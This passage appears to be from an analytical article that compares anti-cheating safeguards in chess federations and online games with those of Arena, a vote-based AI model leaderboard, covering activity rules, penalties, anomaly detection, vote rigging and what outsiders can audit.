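Federations and publishers have commercial interests too. FIDE collects rating fees, so it loses a little income when it refuses to rate a tournament. It also needs famous players, so it may be reluctant to offend them. A publisher that bans an account may lose someone who spends money in the game. Like Arena, federations and publishers depend on honest participants, who will leave if cheating becomes too common.

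The larger difference is who decides disputes. FIDE describes its ethics commission as independent of its president and management board. This mattered in Kramnik's case because the board was a complainant. Players can appeal to a separate chamber, and FIDE publishes the decisions with reasons, so outsiders could read about Arfa's dissent. *Dota 2* players have no such tribunal, and neither do providers or voters on Arena. Arena's policy ends by inviting feedback by email or through GitHub, a site for sharing code.

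### Eight safeguards compared

| Safeguard in games | Would it carry over to Arena? | Does Arena have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of games | As it is | Yes, at least 1,000 votes |
| Activity rules | Needs changing: require recent votes | Partly, through 30 days of access |
| Rating floors | No use, because a low score brings no prize | No |
| Limits on large mismatches | No use, because providers can't choose weak opponents | No |
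| One account per person | Needs changing: limit entries, not companies | For voters, partly; for providers, no fixed limit |
| Full publication of results | Needs changing: leave out the conversations | No, only samples |
| Anomaly detection | As it is, for voters | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Penalties | Needs changing: restrict testing instead of banning companies | Only removal until a new evaluation |

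Chess.com counts playing with several accounts as rating manipulation. Allowing only one account per person also makes sense for Arena's voters, who would otherwise get around any limit on votes by opening more accounts. Restricting each provider to one model would be too strict, because a company may sell a fast model, a cheap one and a powerful one, and customers want to see all three on the leaderboard.

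Team chess has a more suitable rule: in many events, the captain must submit an order of players before the first round and keep to it, so the team can't rearrange them to suit each match. Similarly, a provider could name one model in advance as its candidate for first place, and headlines about the leading company would use only that model. You-Rank-We-Rank extends this idea to all of a provider's models. Either rule would let a provider list many models without giving it many chances at a lucky first place.

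A company might still enter a copy through a partner with a different name. Arena has made this harder by restricting the table to first-party models, a condition that was not in the April 2026 version of its policy. If Arena enforces this rule, it should also make strategic nomination harder, since outsiders could no longer enter slightly altered copies of open-weight models. But Arena would have to decide how much new training makes a copy a separate model.

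**Activity rules.** The FIDE Circuit is a season-long competition that leads to the Candidates. Players in the 2026–27 Circuit must play at least eight tournaments, five of them at the classical time limit, according to IndiaSportsHub's *FIDE’s New Rulebook Explained*. A player's score is the sum of the 12 best results over two years. The minimum discourages players from sitting out, but counting only the best results rewards those who can afford to enter many more than 12 events. Private testing on AI leaderboards similarly rewards companies that enter many versions.

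A provider can withdraw a model from Arena after the required 30 days of access, and the model's score will then rest on old votes. An activity rule could limit the main ranking to models with a certain number of votes from the past three months, and move the others to a historical table. Scores in that table would remain public, and readers could see which models have been tested on recent questions and against recent opponents.

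**Penalties.** When a released model differs from the tested one, Arena only removes it until a new evaluation gives it the score it should have had. Suppose a false second place brings a company publicity worth $1 million before anyone notices, and the chance of discovery is one half. A penalty would have to cost the company more than $2 million to make the deception unprofitable, and returning the model to its proper place costs the company much less.

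A ban like Shevchenko's would be a harsher penalty, but it would also hurt readers. A chess tournament can do without one grandmaster, but a leaderboard without Google's models would no longer show which model people like best. Arena might also hesitate to ban a paying customer. It could instead bar the company from private testing for six months, or publish the scores of every version the company had tested. These penalties would remove the advantage the company had abused and keep its models on the leaderboard.

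Vote rigging needs a different response, because anyone can vote for any model. If Arena punished the model that benefited, a rival could get a model removed by casting a few thousand obviously false votes for it. Arena should delete such votes and punish a provider only if there is evidence that the provider arranged them. Releasebot's collection of Arena announcements from 4 November to 3 December 2026 includes none about vote fraud or a penalty. Either no serious case arose in that month or Arena dealt with it without announcing it.

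**Anomaly detection.** Arena can act on weaker statistical evidence than FIDE because its mistakes do less harm. A grandmaster wrongly convicted of cheating may lose a career, but an honest voter whose votes Arena discards loses almost nothing. According to its changelog, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" on 17 September 2025. It started applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, and the rankings changed only slightly after that update.

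Arena reports that fewer than 4% of votes come from conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, but it gives no such figure for anomalous voters. Publishing that figure each month would show whether attacks were becoming more common, without telling attackers how the filter works.

### What outsiders can audit

The public can only partly audit Arena's leaderboard, although Arena writes in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Anyone can download Arena-Rank, the code that turns votes into scores, and check that it does what Arena describes. Arena also supplies an example that fits a ranking to a sample of about 140,000 votes from July 2025. But separate code prepares the data, so running Arena-Rank doesn't show which votes Arena removed beforehand, or why.

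Since April 2026, outsiders have also been able to download every leaderboard Arena has published since 2023. The dataset covers ten kinds of task and gives the date of each table, so researchers can look for sudden changes in a score and compare their dates with the changelog. They can see that a model gained 15 points in a week, for example, but not whose votes caused it, because the dataset contains scores and not individual votes.

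A sample of votes the size of the July 2025 one is too small to check the order at the top of the leaderboard. It has about 1.5% as many votes as the main text table had in November 2026. If a new model had 5,000 votes and Arena released a random 1.5% of them, outsiders would have 75. Their estimate of the model's score would have a margin of error of about 79 points either way, far more than the gap between first and twelfth place.

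In March 2024 LMSYS said it would periodically share 20% of Arena's votes, including votes on models that had never appeared in the table, which would be labeled "anonymous". Under the current policy, Arena commits to sharing only "portions" of the data. With 20%, outsiders would have 1,000 votes on the new model and a margin of error of about 22 points. They still couldn't confirm which model was first, but they could count the anonymous models and see roughly how often each one had appeared.

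The policy has also become less specific about how Arena pairs models. In the April 2026 version, Arena's example of an adjustment was more frequent battles for new and leading models. The current version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Outsiders can still estimate how often each model is chosen by entering thousands of battles themselves, as Singh and colleagues did, but they would have to do so again each time Arena changed its pairing method.

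FIDE publishes each player's rated results, so outsiders such as Jeff Sonas could find errors the federation had missed. Arena has good reasons not to copy this exactly. Its conversations may contain private information, and Min and colleagues found in simulations of vote rigging that full vote records help attackers.

A limited release would avoid most of these problems. Three months after each battle, Arena could publish the names of the two models, the result, the date, the language and whether a filter had removed the vote, without the conversation or anything that identifies the user. Researchers could then recalculate the main scores and test how much each filter changed them. They couldn't repeat the correction for style unless Arena also included the length and formatting of the answers. They also couldn't judge whether a vote was sensible, and they would learn of an error three months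 late.

Even with full vote records, outsiders couldn't see which providers are Arena's customers, how much they pay or what advice they receive. An independent auditor with access to the contracts and the complete data could compare how Arena treats paying and non-paying providers, and publish the result without revealing trade secrets. Arena has funded academic research on evaluation since February 2026, but researchers who depend on its money are not ideal auditors.

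### Other leaderboards with votes

Some rivals have made different choices about who writes the prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services, opened a leaderboard for image models in 2024. It wrote the prompts itself and generated more than 700 images with each model in advance, and visitors voted on pairs of images. This keeps voters from using strategic prompting. But companies could prepare for a fixed set of prompts if it became known, and the set may not match what people ask for in practice.

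Arena has moved the other way. In February 2026, it dropped its separate image rankings for ready-made and user-written prompts. In its video tests on the chat service Discord, several people could vote on the same pair of videos, so a group of friends could have added many votes to one result. Since March, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote.

Design Arena, where people judge websites and other visual work, used small tournaments when it launched in 2025. Four models answered the same prompt, and the winners of the first comparisons met each other. This gets more information from each prompt, but one careless or dishonest vote also changes which models meet next. Design Arena has the same conflict as Arena because the labs it ranks are also its customers, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*. Sacra credits it with some controls but concludes that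 they don't remove the incentive.
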